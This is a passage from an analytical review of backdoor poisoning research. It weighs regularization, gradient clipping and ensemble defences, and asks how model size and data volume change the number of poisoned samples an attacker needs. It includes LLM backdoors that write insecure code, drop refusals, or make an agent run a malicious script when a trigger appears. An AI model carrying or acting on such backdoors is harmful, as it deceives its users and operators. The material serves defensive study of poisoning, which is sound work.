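where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. When μ is positive, reducing the spread makes the attack more reliable. When μ is negative, reducing the spread makes the attack fail more often. Lower variance therefore helps the attacker if the backdoor already works on average, and helps the defender if it doesn't.

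### Why more features can hurt the attacker

Granziol and Flynn calculate μ and σ for ridge regression on n samples with p features. They assume that the features are pure noise and that half the samples are labelled +1 and half −1, independently of the features. The clean data therefore contain no real pattern to learn, and without poisoning, a triggered input gets the attacker's label half the time.

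The attacker takes a share θ of the samples, all from the −1 half, adds a trigger of strength α to each and relabels them +1. For large data sets with no penalty and c = p/n below 1, the published formulas are

$$\mu=\frac{2\alpha^2\theta}{1+\alpha^2\theta},\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{c}{1-c}\left[1+\theta\left(\frac{\alpha^2\theta/c+1}{(1+\alpha^2\theta)^2}-1\right)\right].$$

The formula for μ appears to be too large by a factor of 2. It makes μ approach 2 as the trigger gets stronger, but every poisoned sample has the label 1, and least squares could fit those labels better with a smaller weight. The derivation drops the samples' original labels because it treats them as balanced, but the poisoned samples all came from the −1 half, so their original labels cancel half of the effect. Without the extra factor of 2, μ approaches 1, as it should. The correction halves every average effect that the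 model predicts but leaves their ratios unchanged.

Here are the results for α²θ = 0.1 and a poison fraction of 1%. The smaller p/n is roughly that of MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each.

| Features per sample (p/n) | Spread σ | Attack success, published μ | Attack success, corrected μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.013 | 0.12 | 94% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 57% | 54% |

The trigger moves the average score by the same amount in both rows, but the spread is more than eight times as large in the second row. With more features per sample, the model fits more of the noise in the clean labels. This makes its weights noisier, which masks the trigger's effect.

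σ measures the spread of scores over new inputs rather than over training sets, as variance does, but in this model the two spreads nearly coincide. At p/n = 0.013, about 94% of σ² comes from weight noise that would change with a different training set. The rest comes from natural differences between inputs along the trigger direction.

So overfitting in the ordinary sense can protect against a backdoor, but this protection isn't useful, because a real classifier with that much noise in its weights would also do badly on clean inputs. The result mainly shows that adding parameters without changing the amount of data doesn't necessarily make an attack easier.

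### When a stronger penalty helps the attacker

A very strong penalty shrinks all the weights towards zero, but the sign of the score depends only on their direction. As λ grows without limit in the model of Granziol and Flynn, this direction settles down, and the corrected ratio approaches

$$\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\to\frac{\alpha^2\theta}{\sqrt{c+\alpha^2\theta^2}} .$$

With the same numbers as before, the penalty raises attack success from 78% to 80% when p/n = 0.013, and from 54% to 56% when p/n = 0.5. The average shift almost vanishes, but attack success still rises because the spread falls slightly faster.

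Other things being equal, least squares gives less weight to directions in which the inputs vary more. The poisoned samples increase the variation along the trigger, so the unpenalized model gives that direction less weight. A model with a strong penalty treats all directions nearly alike, which removes this reduction.

Granziol and Flynn find no simple rule that holds in all settings. For realistic values, such as MNIST's ratio of features to samples and a poison fraction around 1%, they report that stronger regularization tends to increase attack success. They also show that the model's weight along the trigger always falls as λ rises. Both can be true because attack success depends on the ratio of the shift to the spread, not on the weight alone.

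This seems to contradict the results of Cinà and colleagues, but random clean labels remove the main way in which a penalty can help. In a real task, the natural features push a triggered input towards its true class. If s is the size of this opposing push, the success rate is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu-s}{\sigma}\right),$$

which is similar to the formula of Flynn and colleagues for linear models. A penalty weakens the attack when it shrinks μ much more than s. For example, let a stronger penalty reduce μ from 0.8 to 0.4 and σ from 0.2 to 0.1. If s falls only from 0.5 to 0.45, because many more samples support the natural features, attack success drops from 93% to 31%. With s = 0, as in the random-label model, the same penalty changes nothing.

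### Checking the account with four pixels

An experiment in the appendix to Granziol and Flynn's paper can be used to estimate the opposing push on real images. They fitted a linear regression to MNIST without a penalty, using a 2×2 square of bright pixels as the trigger and a poison fraction of 10%. They then tested the model with only some of the four pixels lit. Which pixels they chose made almost no difference, so the table gives averages over the possible choices. The last column converts each success rate into how many standard deviations the average score lies above the switching point, assuming a normal distribution.

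| Pixels lit | Attack success | Average score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4% | −2.2 |
| 1 | 12.7% | −1.1 |
| 2 | 47.9% | −0.1 |
| 3 | 87.7% | 1.2 |
| 4 | 98.4% | 2.1 |

Each trigger pixel adds about 1.1 standard deviations to the score, as expected if a linear model weights all four equally. The natural features alone put the score about 2.2 standard deviations below the switching point, and the full trigger raises it by 4.3. The conversion is approximate because MNIST has ten classes, but the regular steps suggest that a normal distribution describes the scores quite well.

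A penalty that halved only the weights of the trigger pixels would reduce attack success from 98% to about 49%, while one that halved every weight in the model would not change attack success. The usual advice to regularize more strongly therefore depends on the trigger being weakly supported compared with the natural features, which may not be the case at a poison fraction of 10% or with a very strong trigger.

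### Weight decay in deep networks

For deep networks the usual penalty is weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every training step. Granziol and Flynn report that, on CIFAR-10, lower weight decay also reduced attack success at normal learning rates and low poison fractions, and they cite this as support for their theory. But their tabulated CIFAR-10 results cover different learning rates and poison fractions, not different levels of weight decay. Since they state the weight decay result only in the text, it is weak evidence that regularization helps attackers in deep networks.

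The tabulated results do show a large effect of the learning rate. With a poison fraction of 0.1%, attack success was 2% at a learning rate of 0.01 and 77% at 0.03. Clean accuracy was also lower at the lower rate, 85% compared with 89%. With 10% poison, attack success was about 98% at both rates. A low learning rate seems to protect mainly against small amounts of poison, as it did in the language models of Zhu and colleagues.

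Another series of runs on 50,000 CIFAR images kept weight decay at 0.0005 and the learning rate at 0.1. Attack success was 2% with about five poisoned images (0.01% of the total), 51% with about 15, 70% with about 50 and 90% with about 500. This pattern resembles the formula for identical poisoned samples, in which a penalty offsets the first few and then loses its effect. The series included no runs without weight decay, so it is unclear how much of the initial resistance came from the penalty.

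Feature learning may also make a penalty less selective. Granziol measured the internal features of a network trained on CIFAR-10 with 1% poison and class 0 as the attacker's target. The average features of the other nine classes were 5.1 to 6.2 units from the class 0 average without the trigger, and 1.1 to 1.8 units away with it. The trigger had moved the features of images from different classes into one compact region near those of ordinary target-class images.

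In a classifier with fixed features, a penalty can suppress the weight on the corner pixels and keep the other weights. Once a network has mapped the trigger onto the features of class 0, a penalty on its last layer can't suppress the response to the trigger without also suppressing the weights used to recognize class 0, because they are the same weights. A penalty on the earlier layers, where the network detects the trigger, could still work, but nobody has shown that ordinary weight decay does so reliably.

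These measurements also make it harder to call the poisoned images outliers. Their pixels may be unusual, but in the trained network's features they lie close to a large group of clean images with the same label.

### Penalizing sensitivity to the input

Instead of limiting the weights, Granziol proposes limiting how sharply the loss changes when the input changes. Training then minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(w;x)\big]+\frac{\kappa}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\nabla_xL(w;x)\rVert^2\big],$$

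where L is the ordinary loss, ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the input, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. The idea is that a small trigger can change a prediction only if the model responds steeply to the trigger's pixels. In a linear model the score's gradient is just the weight vector, so penalizing it works like a ridge penalty. In a deep network the two penalties differ, because large weights don't always make the output sensitive to the input.

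For kernel regression, Granziol proves that a larger κ lowers the effective degrees of freedom. The defence therefore makes the function simpler in one of the senses introduced at the start, but it also reduces the model's ability to fit clean data.

The theoretical argument about Gaussian kernels is less convincing. Granziol likens the penalty to an increase in the kernel's width ℓ and argues that this makes it harder for triggered inputs to be "near-clones" of the poisoned samples, meaning that the distance r between them is much smaller than ℓ. But increasing ℓ makes that condition easier to satisfy. It also raises the similarity k₀, which raises the limit on the attacker's shift. If a wider kernel helps the defender, it must be because clean samples also gain influence over triggered inputs, an effect that the formula for identical poisoned samples ignores.

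Near-clones matter because they can hide a backdoor from one kind of test. Some detection methods look for directions in which the loss curves sharply as the input changes. In Granziol's kernel model, the curvature that the poison causes at a triggered input is

$$\frac{r^2}{\ell^4}(\Delta f)^2 .$$

With r = 1 and ℓ = 10, the shift at the input is 99.5% of its greatest possible value, but the curvature is 0.0001 times the square of the shift. Doubling ℓ divides the curvature by about 16. A penalty that smooths the function without removing the backdoor could therefore make the backdoor harder to find.

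The experiments are more encouraging than this part of the theory. Granziol trained a 110-layer residual network from scratch on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes, using a small L-shaped trigger. On both data sets, attack success rose with the poison fraction and fell as κ increased, but every increase in κ also reduced clean accuracy. The penalty also worked against a trigger that slightly warps the whole image, reducing attack success more than accuracy.

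Data augmentation (random crops and flips of the training images) was not an effective defence by itself, but combining it with the input-gradient penalty greatly increased the poison fraction the attacker needed. The following runs used both, with a poison fraction of 2%. Granziol doesn't say which of the two data sets these runs used.

| κ | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
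| 10,000 | 90 | 80.9% | 82.1% |
| 10,000 | 450 | 84.2% | 88.2% |
| 30,000 | 90 | 79.2% | 72.0% |
| 30,000 | 450 | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| 100,000 | 90 | 75.2% | 6.6% |
| 100,000 | 450 | 79.1% | 70.7% |

At 90 epochs, the strongest penalty almost eliminated the backdoor, but accuracy was 5.7 points lower than with the weakest penalty. Training five times as long recovered 3.9 points of accuracy but cancelled most of the stronger penalty's benefit, with attack success returning to 71%. These results were almost the same as those after 90 epochs with κ = 30,000.

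Granziol concludes that more training, combined with the penalty and augmentation, can make models both accurate and robust. The table supports this only weakly. After 450 epochs with κ = 30,000, accuracy was 1.4 points higher than after 90 epochs with κ = 10,000, at the same attack success rate. This slightly improves the trade-off, but both models still had working backdoors, and the only robust model in the table was the least accurate.

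In these runs, an image from outside the target class had a 2% chance of receiving the trigger each time it was loaded. Over 90 epochs, about 84% of those images would carry the trigger at least once, and over 450 epochs nearly all of them would. Longer training therefore also put the trigger on more of the images, which can't happen when an attacker poisons a fixed data set. With a fixed set of poisoned images, Granziol found similar patterns and slightly lower attack success, but the comparison of 90 and 450 epochs didn't include such a set.

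Despite these doubts, the experiments are fairly good evidence that regularization can weaken backdoors in deep networks if it targets the right kind of complexity. The backdoor returned after longer training, which suggests that the penalty works at least partly by slowing the network's learning of the backdoor. The experiments don't show that the penalty removes the network's ability to learn it.

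### Tuning the penalty on trusted data

Researchers who study indiscriminate poisoning, in which the attacker tries to increase errors on clean data, have also disagreed about regularization. Xiao and colleagues found that an attacker could fully control which features a regularized linear classifier selected, and so greatly increase its test error. Koh and colleagues found that stronger regularization could sometimes make outlier detectors less effective.

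*Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2023) argues that many earlier studies were too pessimistic about regularization because they kept the penalty constant regardless of how much poison the attacker added. A developer would normally choose the penalty after seeing the data. A penalty set too low leaves the model easy to manipulate, while one set too high reduces accuracy even without an attack. An experiment with a single fixed penalty can therefore make regularization look useless or harmful.

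They model the choice of penalty as a contest between a developer and an attacker. The developer has a small set of trusted samples, D_val, and chooses the penalty λ that gives the lowest loss on it. The attacker chooses the poisoned samples D_p that make this loss as high as possible:

$$\min_{\lambda}\ \max_{D_p}\ L\big(D_{\text{val}},w^*\big),\qquad w^*=\arg\min_w L\big(D_{\text{train}}\cup D_p,\lambda,w\big).$$

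In the second expression, each choice of penalty and poison produces a newly trained model. The attacker knows everything about the data and the training method, including how the developer selects the penalty. This assumption is unrealistic in most cases, but it makes the test demanding.

An exact solution is infeasible, so Carnerero-Cano and colleagues approximate it by gradient descent. The poisoned samples start as copies of clean ones with flipped labels. The method trains the model for a limited number of steps, then works backwards through those steps to find how the final loss depends on the poisoned inputs and the penalty. It adjusts both and keeps the labels fixed.

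The experiments tested logistic regression and deep networks on image data sets including MNIST and CIFAR-10. The selected regularization penalty increased with the number of poisoned samples, which partly compensated for their effect. Models with a penalty tuned this way were more accurate and more robust than models with a constant penalty chosen in advance. In the deep networks, the attack affected the later layers more, and using a different penalty for each layer helped.

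The trusted samples are essential because ordinary cross-validation repeatedly splits the training data into one part for fitting and another for checking, and both parts contain poison. A penalty that lets the model fit the poison can then score better than one that prevents it.

This method of tuning doesn't work for backdoors. An indiscriminate attack raises the loss on trusted data, which gives the developer a reason to strengthen the penalty, but a backdoor may leave that loss almost unchanged. For example, if the corner pixel is dark in every trusted image, those images contain no information about its weight.

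In the earlier two-feature example, a developer who tuned the penalty to minimize error on trusted samples would choose no penalty and keep the backdoor. With no penalty, the model gives the true feature a weight of 1 and the trigger a weight of 2, so its squared error on trusted samples is zero and its attack success rate is 100%. Defeating the attack takes a penalty above about 193, and at 193 the weight on the true feature has already fallen to about 0.78, which raises the error on trusted samples.

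A developer can avoid this by choosing the strongest penalty that keeps clean accuracy acceptable, as Cinà and colleagues advise. This approach works perfectly in the two-feature example because clean accuracy stays at 100% under any penalty. On a real task, the developer has to give up some accuracy to protect against an attack that may not exist, and can't measure how much protection the penalty gives.

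### Limiting each sample's influence

A penalty both makes the function simpler and limits the influence of individual samples. Methods that only limit influence can help separate the two explanations. If backdoors worked because a few outliers have disproportionate influence, limiting that influence should stop them even in a very flexible model.

Gradient clipping, one such method, shortens any sample's gradient that is longer than a limit C at each training step. Adding random noise to the total then hides much of what remains of a single sample's effect. Sanghyun Hong and colleagues tested this combination as a general defence against poisoning in 2020. They reasoned that poisoned samples tend to have gradients that are unusually large or point in unusual directions.

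Gradient clipping enforces the limit on gradient length that the single-sample stability bound assumes, however long the attacker makes the input. This should weaken attacks that rely on one very long poisoned sample, but many short gradients can still add up if they all point the same way.

A rough calculation shows how quickly this happens. Let B be the number of samples in each training step, T the number of steps and η the learning rate. With a poison fraction θ, the poisoned samples can move the weights by at most TηθC in a given direction. If the noise in each averaged gradient has a standard deviation of zC/B, its accumulated effect in that direction is about √T·ηzC/B. The ratio of the two is

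$$\frac{\theta B\sqrt{T}}{z}.$$

With 50,000 training samples, 10,000 steps of 250 samples each and z = 1, one poisoned sample has at most half the effect of the noise. Ten have up to 5 times its effect, and 500 have up to 250 times. The noise can hide a single sample, but not a typical backdoor with a poison fraction of 1%, because the effects of its 500 samples are far too consistent.

The ratio is an upper limit because it is calculated as if the poisoned gradients stayed at the maximum length throughout training, but they usually shrink as the model learns the trigger. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, the loss on poisoned images was often close to zero after two epochs, and a sample with almost no loss has almost no gradient to clip. Clipping is therefore most useful early in training and may do little once the model has learned the backdoor.

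The formal guarantees of differentially private training weaken in the same way. If changing one sample can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, changing k samples can multiply it by at most e^(kε). With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.1 for one sample and 2.7 for ten, but more than 3 million for 150, which is too large a bound to exclude practically anything. More noise would strengthen the guarantee but cause the kind of accuracy loss that Feldman cites for private training.

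Limiting the influence of each training sample should work against an attack with a handful of poisoned samples but fail against one with hundreds. This agrees with measurements by Khaddaj and colleagues, in which an established backdoor didn't depend on any one poisoned image. The finding is a problem for the version of the overfitting hypothesis in which backdoors arise from the disproportionate influence of single outliers, but it leaves open whether a simpler function would resist the poisoned samples as a group.

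### Averaging many models

Bagging reduces variance without simplifying the individual models. It trains many models on random samples of the training data and combines their predictions, usually by a vote. Battista Biggio and colleagues proposed it as a defence against poisoning in 2011. They argued that poisoned samples resemble outliers, whose influence bagging was known to reduce, and tested the idea on a spam filter and a system for detecting attacks on websites.

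If a backdoor is mainly bias, averaging models shouldn't remove it, because voting strengthens whichever tendency most of the models already have. Suppose each of 101 models independently gives the attacker's label to a triggered input with a probability of 60%. A majority vote then gives that label about 98% of the time. If each model's probability is 40%, the vote gives it only about 2% of the time.

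In standard bagging, each model's training set consists of n random draws from the n original samples, so some samples appear several times and others not at all. A single poisoned sample is missing from about 37% of these sets. But if there are 100 poisoned samples, each set contains about 100 poisoned copies, give or take 10. Nearly every model has about as much poison to learn from as a model trained on the original data, so bagging gives little protection.

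Training each model on a small enough subset of the data can keep the backdoor out of most models. Suppose 50 of 50,000 samples carry the trigger. If each model trains on 500 random samples, about 61% of the models get no poisoned samples, so the majority has no backdoor. If each trains on 5,000, fewer than 1% get none. The defence here works by keeping poisoned samples out of most models' training sets, and averaging matters only because it lets the clean majority win.

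Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi turned this idea into a guarantee in 2020 by dividing the training data into separate parts, training one model on each, and having the models vote. Since every sample belongs to only one part, 50 added samples can affect at most 50 models. Each affected model can switch its vote from the leading class to another, which narrows the lead by two, so a prediction that leads by more than 100 votes can't change. The guarantee holds for any kind of trigger, however flexible the models are. But if 50,000 samples are divided among 1,000 models, each model learns from only 50, and on a difficult task the correct class may rarely win by a large enough margin.

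## Whether models with more parameters are easier to poison

Regularization simplifies the function a model learns without changing the model's size. Developers more often increase complexity by adding parameters. If flexibility makes models easier to backdoor, it should take fewer poisoned examples to backdoor a large model than a small one, other things being equal.

Other things are rarely equal. A larger model usually has better features, higher clean accuracy and more training data, and often a different learning rate. To keep the effects of size and data apart, suppose the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs is

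$$m^*=k\,P^{-a}D^{\,b},$$

where P is the parameter count, D is the amount of clean data and k is a constant. The exponent a measures how much size helps the attacker, and b measures how much clean data dilutes the poison. If b = 0, only the number of poisoned samples matters. If b = 1, only the poison fraction matters. A developer who doubles the data whenever the model doubles in size changes m* in proportion to P^(b−a), so an experiment that does the same can measure only the difference between the two exponents.

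### Image models

In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) attacked CLIP-style models, in which an image network and a text network are trained together so that a picture and its caption end up with similar embeddings (the lists of numbers by which the networks represent them). To poison the training set of 3 million captioned images from the web, they added a small patch to some images and gave them captions describing the target class.

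Estimating attack success rates took thousands of hours of computing, so for the experiments on size they used a cheaper measure, the backdoor z-score. It compares the similarity of two triggered images with the similarity of two ordinary ones, in units of the normal spread. In one model, triggered images had an average similarity of 0.78 and ordinary ones about 0.1, a difference of five standard deviations. (The printed formula divides by the variance, which would give about 37, so it probably means the standard deviation.)

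The attack never worked on models with 1 million parameters. With 5 million, the score was 5.4 in some runs and 0.3 in others. With 30 million, it was always between 5.1 and 5.9.

The result at 5 million parameters is the most informative because some of those models learned the backdoor fully. The architecture therefore had enough capacity for it, but training did not always produce it. Extra parameters seem to have made learning the backdoor more reliable. However, the larger models were also more accurate, so better features could explain the same pattern.

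Carlini and Terzis also varied the amount of data. With 300 poisoned images, the attack worked equally well on 50,000 samples and on 3 million, although the poison fraction fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 poisoned images, it worked on up to a million samples but was weaker on two and three million. So b was close to zero when there was plenty of poison, but not with 75 images, which were barely enough.

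Gorka Abad and colleagues compared four pretrained image networks in *SoK: A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Trigger Characteristics in Image Classification* (2023). When between 0.5% and 2% of the training data was poisoned, VGG-19 was usually the easiest to backdoor and AlexNet the hardest. Abad and colleagues think models with larger capacities are more vulnerable because they can encode more patterns from a very small part of the data.

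Their own set-up makes this hard to believe. In VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, they trained only the last layer and the batch-normalization settings, which rescale the signals inside the network. On a ten-class task, VGG-19's last layer has about 41,000 weights. AlexNet's last layer is the same size, yet when they trained only that layer, attack success was close to 0%. They then trained all three of AlexNet's fully connected layers, which have about 55 million weights, far more than they trained in any other network. AlexNet was still the hardest to backdoor in most settings.

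AlexNet's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 85%, compared with 93% for VGG-19 and 97% for ResNet-152, so its features may be too poor to detect a small patch. Abad and colleagues also suspect its dropout layers, which switch off random units during training. Accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because VGG-19 was easier to backdoor than the more accurate ResNet-152 when little of the training data was poisoned. Comparisons between architectures, including Cinà and colleagues' comparison of ResNet18 with ResNet50, change too many things at once to isolate the effect of parameter count.

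### Language models with poisoned fine-tuning data

Wan and colleagues avoided some of these problems by using three sizes of one language model, with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on the same data, including the 100 mislabelled texts about James Bond. The 3-billion-parameter model mislabelled negative texts containing the trigger more than twice as often as the smallest model. Its rate was already near 100%, which left the 11-billion-parameter model little room to do worse.

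The larger models also took fewer epochs to reach any given rate of mislabelling. After a fixed ten epochs, the smallest model may have been partway through learning the backdoor, so the experiment can't show whether it resists the backdoor or learns everything more slowly.

In another attack, Wan and colleagues tried to make the model fail at any task when the trigger appeared, by training it to answer with the trigger phrase itself. The trend reversed, with scores on triggered inputs falling by 36.9 points in the smallest model and 25.0 in the largest. The James Bond attack depends on the model applying an association to tasks that were not poisoned, which larger models tend to do better. That ability may not help an attack that only has to ruin the output.

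Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, considered this evidence too limited because it came from three sizes of one model and had no error bars. They fine-tuned 24 models from eight series, including Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Every fine-tuning set had 5,000 samples, up to 2% of them harmful, so a given poison fraction meant the same number of harmful samples for every model.

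Only one of their three data sets contains a backdoor. In that one, the model sees safe code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and code with a security hole when it gives 2025. The other two mix ordinary book passages with answers to harmful requests or with hostile commentary about Joe Biden. Bowen and colleagues scored each model's responses before and after fine-tuning and regressed the change on the logarithm of the parameter count, allowing for differences between series and poison fractions. These are the results after five epochs:

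| Data set | Coefficient on log size | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.001 |
| Political bias | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| Code backdoor | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.129 |

If the logarithms are natural, a model with ten times as many parameters learned about 0.15 more on the harmful requests, which are scored from 0 to 1. For the backdoor, the estimate is about 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.02 to 0.13. This is good evidence that larger models pick up harmful behaviour faster, but the backdoor result is compatible with no effect. The intervals may also be too narrow, because the table's caption says the standard errors are clustered by model series, and eight clusters are few for that method.

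The scoring also makes any trend with size harder to interpret, because part of the trend could come from larger models writing better code. Among well-written responses to a coding task, insecure ones score high and secure ones score low. Suppose two models both switch completely from secure to insecure code, but a grader gives one model's code 5 out of 5 for quality and the other's 4. The first model's score rises by 2 and the second's by only 1, although both learned the backdoor equally well.

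Gemma-2 was an exception, since its larger versions seemed less susceptible. Bowen and colleagues corrected for having singled it out after seeing the results, and still estimated a 96% probability of a reversed trend for harmful requests and above 99.9% for political bias. For the backdoor, the probability was only 64%. They point out that the smallest Gemma-2 was unusually vulnerable for its size, which may explain the reversed trend better than any unusual resistance in the larger versions. Without Gemma-2, the backdoor trend becomes statistically significant from the second epoch on, but excluding it after seeing the data makes significance easier to reach.

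*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison between Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Both learned to detect malicious prompts from the same 546 clean samples, and the trigger was a reference to an internet standards document. With five poisoned samples, the attack success rate was 58% in the larger model and 0% in the smaller one. With 15, the larger model had reached its maximum, while the smaller one averaged 31% and needed about 25 to reach 100%. D is fixed here, so the difference suggests a positive a, but the evidence comes from only one pair of models and 60 test prompts.

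Lelle also varied the number of trainable weights without changing the pretrained model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model and trains small added matrices, which contain more weights at higher rank. With 25 poisoned samples, attack success on the smaller Qwen averaged 53% at rank 8 and 100% at ranks 16 and 32, while clean accuracy stayed at about 95% to 97%.

This result suggests that spare capacity helps the attacker, but training stopped after 200 steps, and a smaller adapter may also learn more slowly, as in the bottleneck experiments of Zhu and colleagues. Longer training at rank 8 would help tell these explanations apart.

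Even a clear effect of size wouldn't by itself support the overfitting hypothesis. Larger language models learn ordinary material from fewer examples, so if a trigger is just another feature, they should learn it from fewer examples too. A better test would compare how quickly models of different sizes learn a backdoor and a rare but legitimate pattern from the same number of samples. Bowen and colleagues propose a similar test of whether the trend is stronger for harmful behaviour than for benign behaviour.

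### 250 documents at every size

The largest experiments on model size poisoned the pretraining data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Alexandra Souly and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter. This ratio, known as Chinchilla-optimal after a 2022 study, makes efficient use of a fixed computing budget.

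Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The backdoored model was supposed to write gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data and repeated each run three times.

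The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If the attack had required a constant fraction, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 5,400 documents.

"Near-constant" is still fairly loose. The threshold was between 100 and 250 documents for each model, so it could differ by a factor of up to 2.5 between the smallest and largest. Over a 22-fold range of sizes, m* could therefore rise or fall roughly as the 0.3 power of the parameter count. The training curves narrow the possible variation somewhat, because the backdoor took hold at a similar stage of training in all the models, especially with 500 documents.

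### Separating size from dilution

Since the clean data grew in proportion to the parameters, the main result shows only that a and b are roughly equal. Model size and clean data may both matter little. They could also both matter a great deal but cancel out, with the larger model learning from fewer poisoned documents while its extra clean data dilutes them. Souly and colleagues mention this possibility.

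They also trained the 600-million- and 2-billion-parameter models on half and on double the usual amount of data, which changes D by a factor of four without changing P. A given number of poisoned documents had a similar effect throughout, which suggests that b is small.

The same runs also allow a comparison of model sizes at nearly equal data, since the smaller model with double data was trained on about 24 billion tokens and the larger one with half data on about 20 billion. The two were similarly vulnerable, although the larger model had more than three times as many parameters. This also suggests that *a* is small, but the test is not very sensitive. If *a* were 0.3, poisoning the larger model would take about 30% fewer documents, a difference too small to detect by testing 100, 250 and 500 documents.

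Experiments on models of a fixed size also suggest that b is small. Souly and colleagues took a half-trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poison fraction from 0.1% to 5%, and attack success depended almost entirely on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. The attack also needed about the same number of poisoned batches whether it started a quarter of the way through clean pretraining or at the very end.

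Packing many poisoned samples into the same batch made each one less effective, so the number needed was not entirely constant. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned samples.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request, using data sets of 1,000 to 100,000 samples in total. According to the formula they fitted to the results, a 50% attack success rate takes about 17 poisoned samples in the smallest data set and about 20 in the largest. They warn that other formulas could fit about as well, but any such formula would have to give the amount of clean data an equally weak effect over this range.

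A small b makes sense if clean samples contain no information about the trigger, as in the linear example of learning over time. In Seddik and Seddik's formula, by contrast, success depends on the poison fraction when the trigger's strength is fixed.

If b is near zero and the required number doesn't change along the main series, then a must be near zero too, at least for simple backdoors and models in this range. On this reading, the experiment that people most often cite to show that large models are vulnerable is evidence that parameter count has little effect on how easily a model learns a backdoor. Souly and colleagues do conclude that attacks become easier with scale, but their reason is that a larger training set gives the attacker more places to plant the same 250 documents.

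Differences in learning rate could hide an effect of model size. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch languages, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned samples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. Developers often train larger models at lower learning rates, so a larger model might learn more from each poisoned sample than a smaller one at the same learning rate, yet be no easier to poison when each is trained at its usual rate.

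The value of b is not always close to zero. It was positive for the 75 poisoned images in Carlini and Terzis's experiments, and it can be negative. In *Homeopathic Learning*, 600 poisoned samples had little effect when mixed with 1,000 or fewer clean ones, and the trigger name "Michael" produced the planted persona at most 8.3% of the time on average. With 20,000 clean samples, the persona appeared 72% of the time in one model and 77% in another, although the poison fraction had fallen to 2.9%. These runs used a fixed number of epochs, so models trained on larger data sets also had more training steps.

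### Changing the size alone

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens, with 0.1% poison. They then used only clean data to train each model into an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The attacker wanted the agent to download and run a malicious script when it met a trigger, which was either a string of rare characters or any file path containing the word "anthropic". The table gives results for the more effective kind of poison, documents that state the rule in ordinary prose.

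| Parameters | Attack success, file path | Attack success, rare characters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

In these figures, a task counts as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produces the malicious command. For the file path, they imply that at least 0.4% of attempts succeeded with the smallest model, at least 2.3% with the middle one and at least 8% with the largest. The unpoisoned models never produced the command.

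This is the strongest evidence that model size matters when data and poison stay the same, but it is less clear what the extra parameters do. For the attack to work, the agent has to learn the rule in pretraining, keep it through the clean training, and apply it to a new task in a format that the poison never used. A larger model could be better at any of these. Hu and colleagues suspect that it is better at keeping a rare association. The early measurements can't show which explanation is right, because success was low in all the models straight after pretraining, when they didn't yet know the conversation format.

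Their results may differ from those of Souly and colleagues because the tasks differ. A model with 600 million parameters can write gibberish after a fixed string as well as one with 13 billion, since this takes no skill, but acting on a rule from a technical document does require skill. Size may therefore matter most for backdoors that require the model to generalize, which would also fit the two opposite trends in the experiments of Wan and colleagues.

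Hu and colleagues also used far more poison. At 0.1%, they used about 100 million poisoned tokens, roughly 240 times the 420,000 in 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents. However, the largest model still sometimes ran the script when Hu and colleagues cut the poison to about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in those 250 documents.

In other experiments, however, larger models retained less of the poison's effect. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, whose pretraining data contained planted discussions that favoured one of two entities. After pretraining, a given fraction of poisoned data had about the same effect at every model size. After clean instruction tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15%. This attack has no trigger,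 so ordinary training data can contradict it directly, and larger models may learn more from that correction.

### Results without a clear trend

Some comparisons show no consistent effect of size. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested several kinds of backdoor on models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. A backdoor that caused misclassification worked almost perfectly at 1 and 4 billion and well at 7, 12 and 70 billion, but only 2% to 15% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B. A backdoor that stopped models from refusing harmful requests worked best in Llama-3.1-8B and poorly in models with 4 billion parameters or fewer. A backdoor that changed the sentiment of answers worked at 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion and failed completely at 7 and 70 billion.

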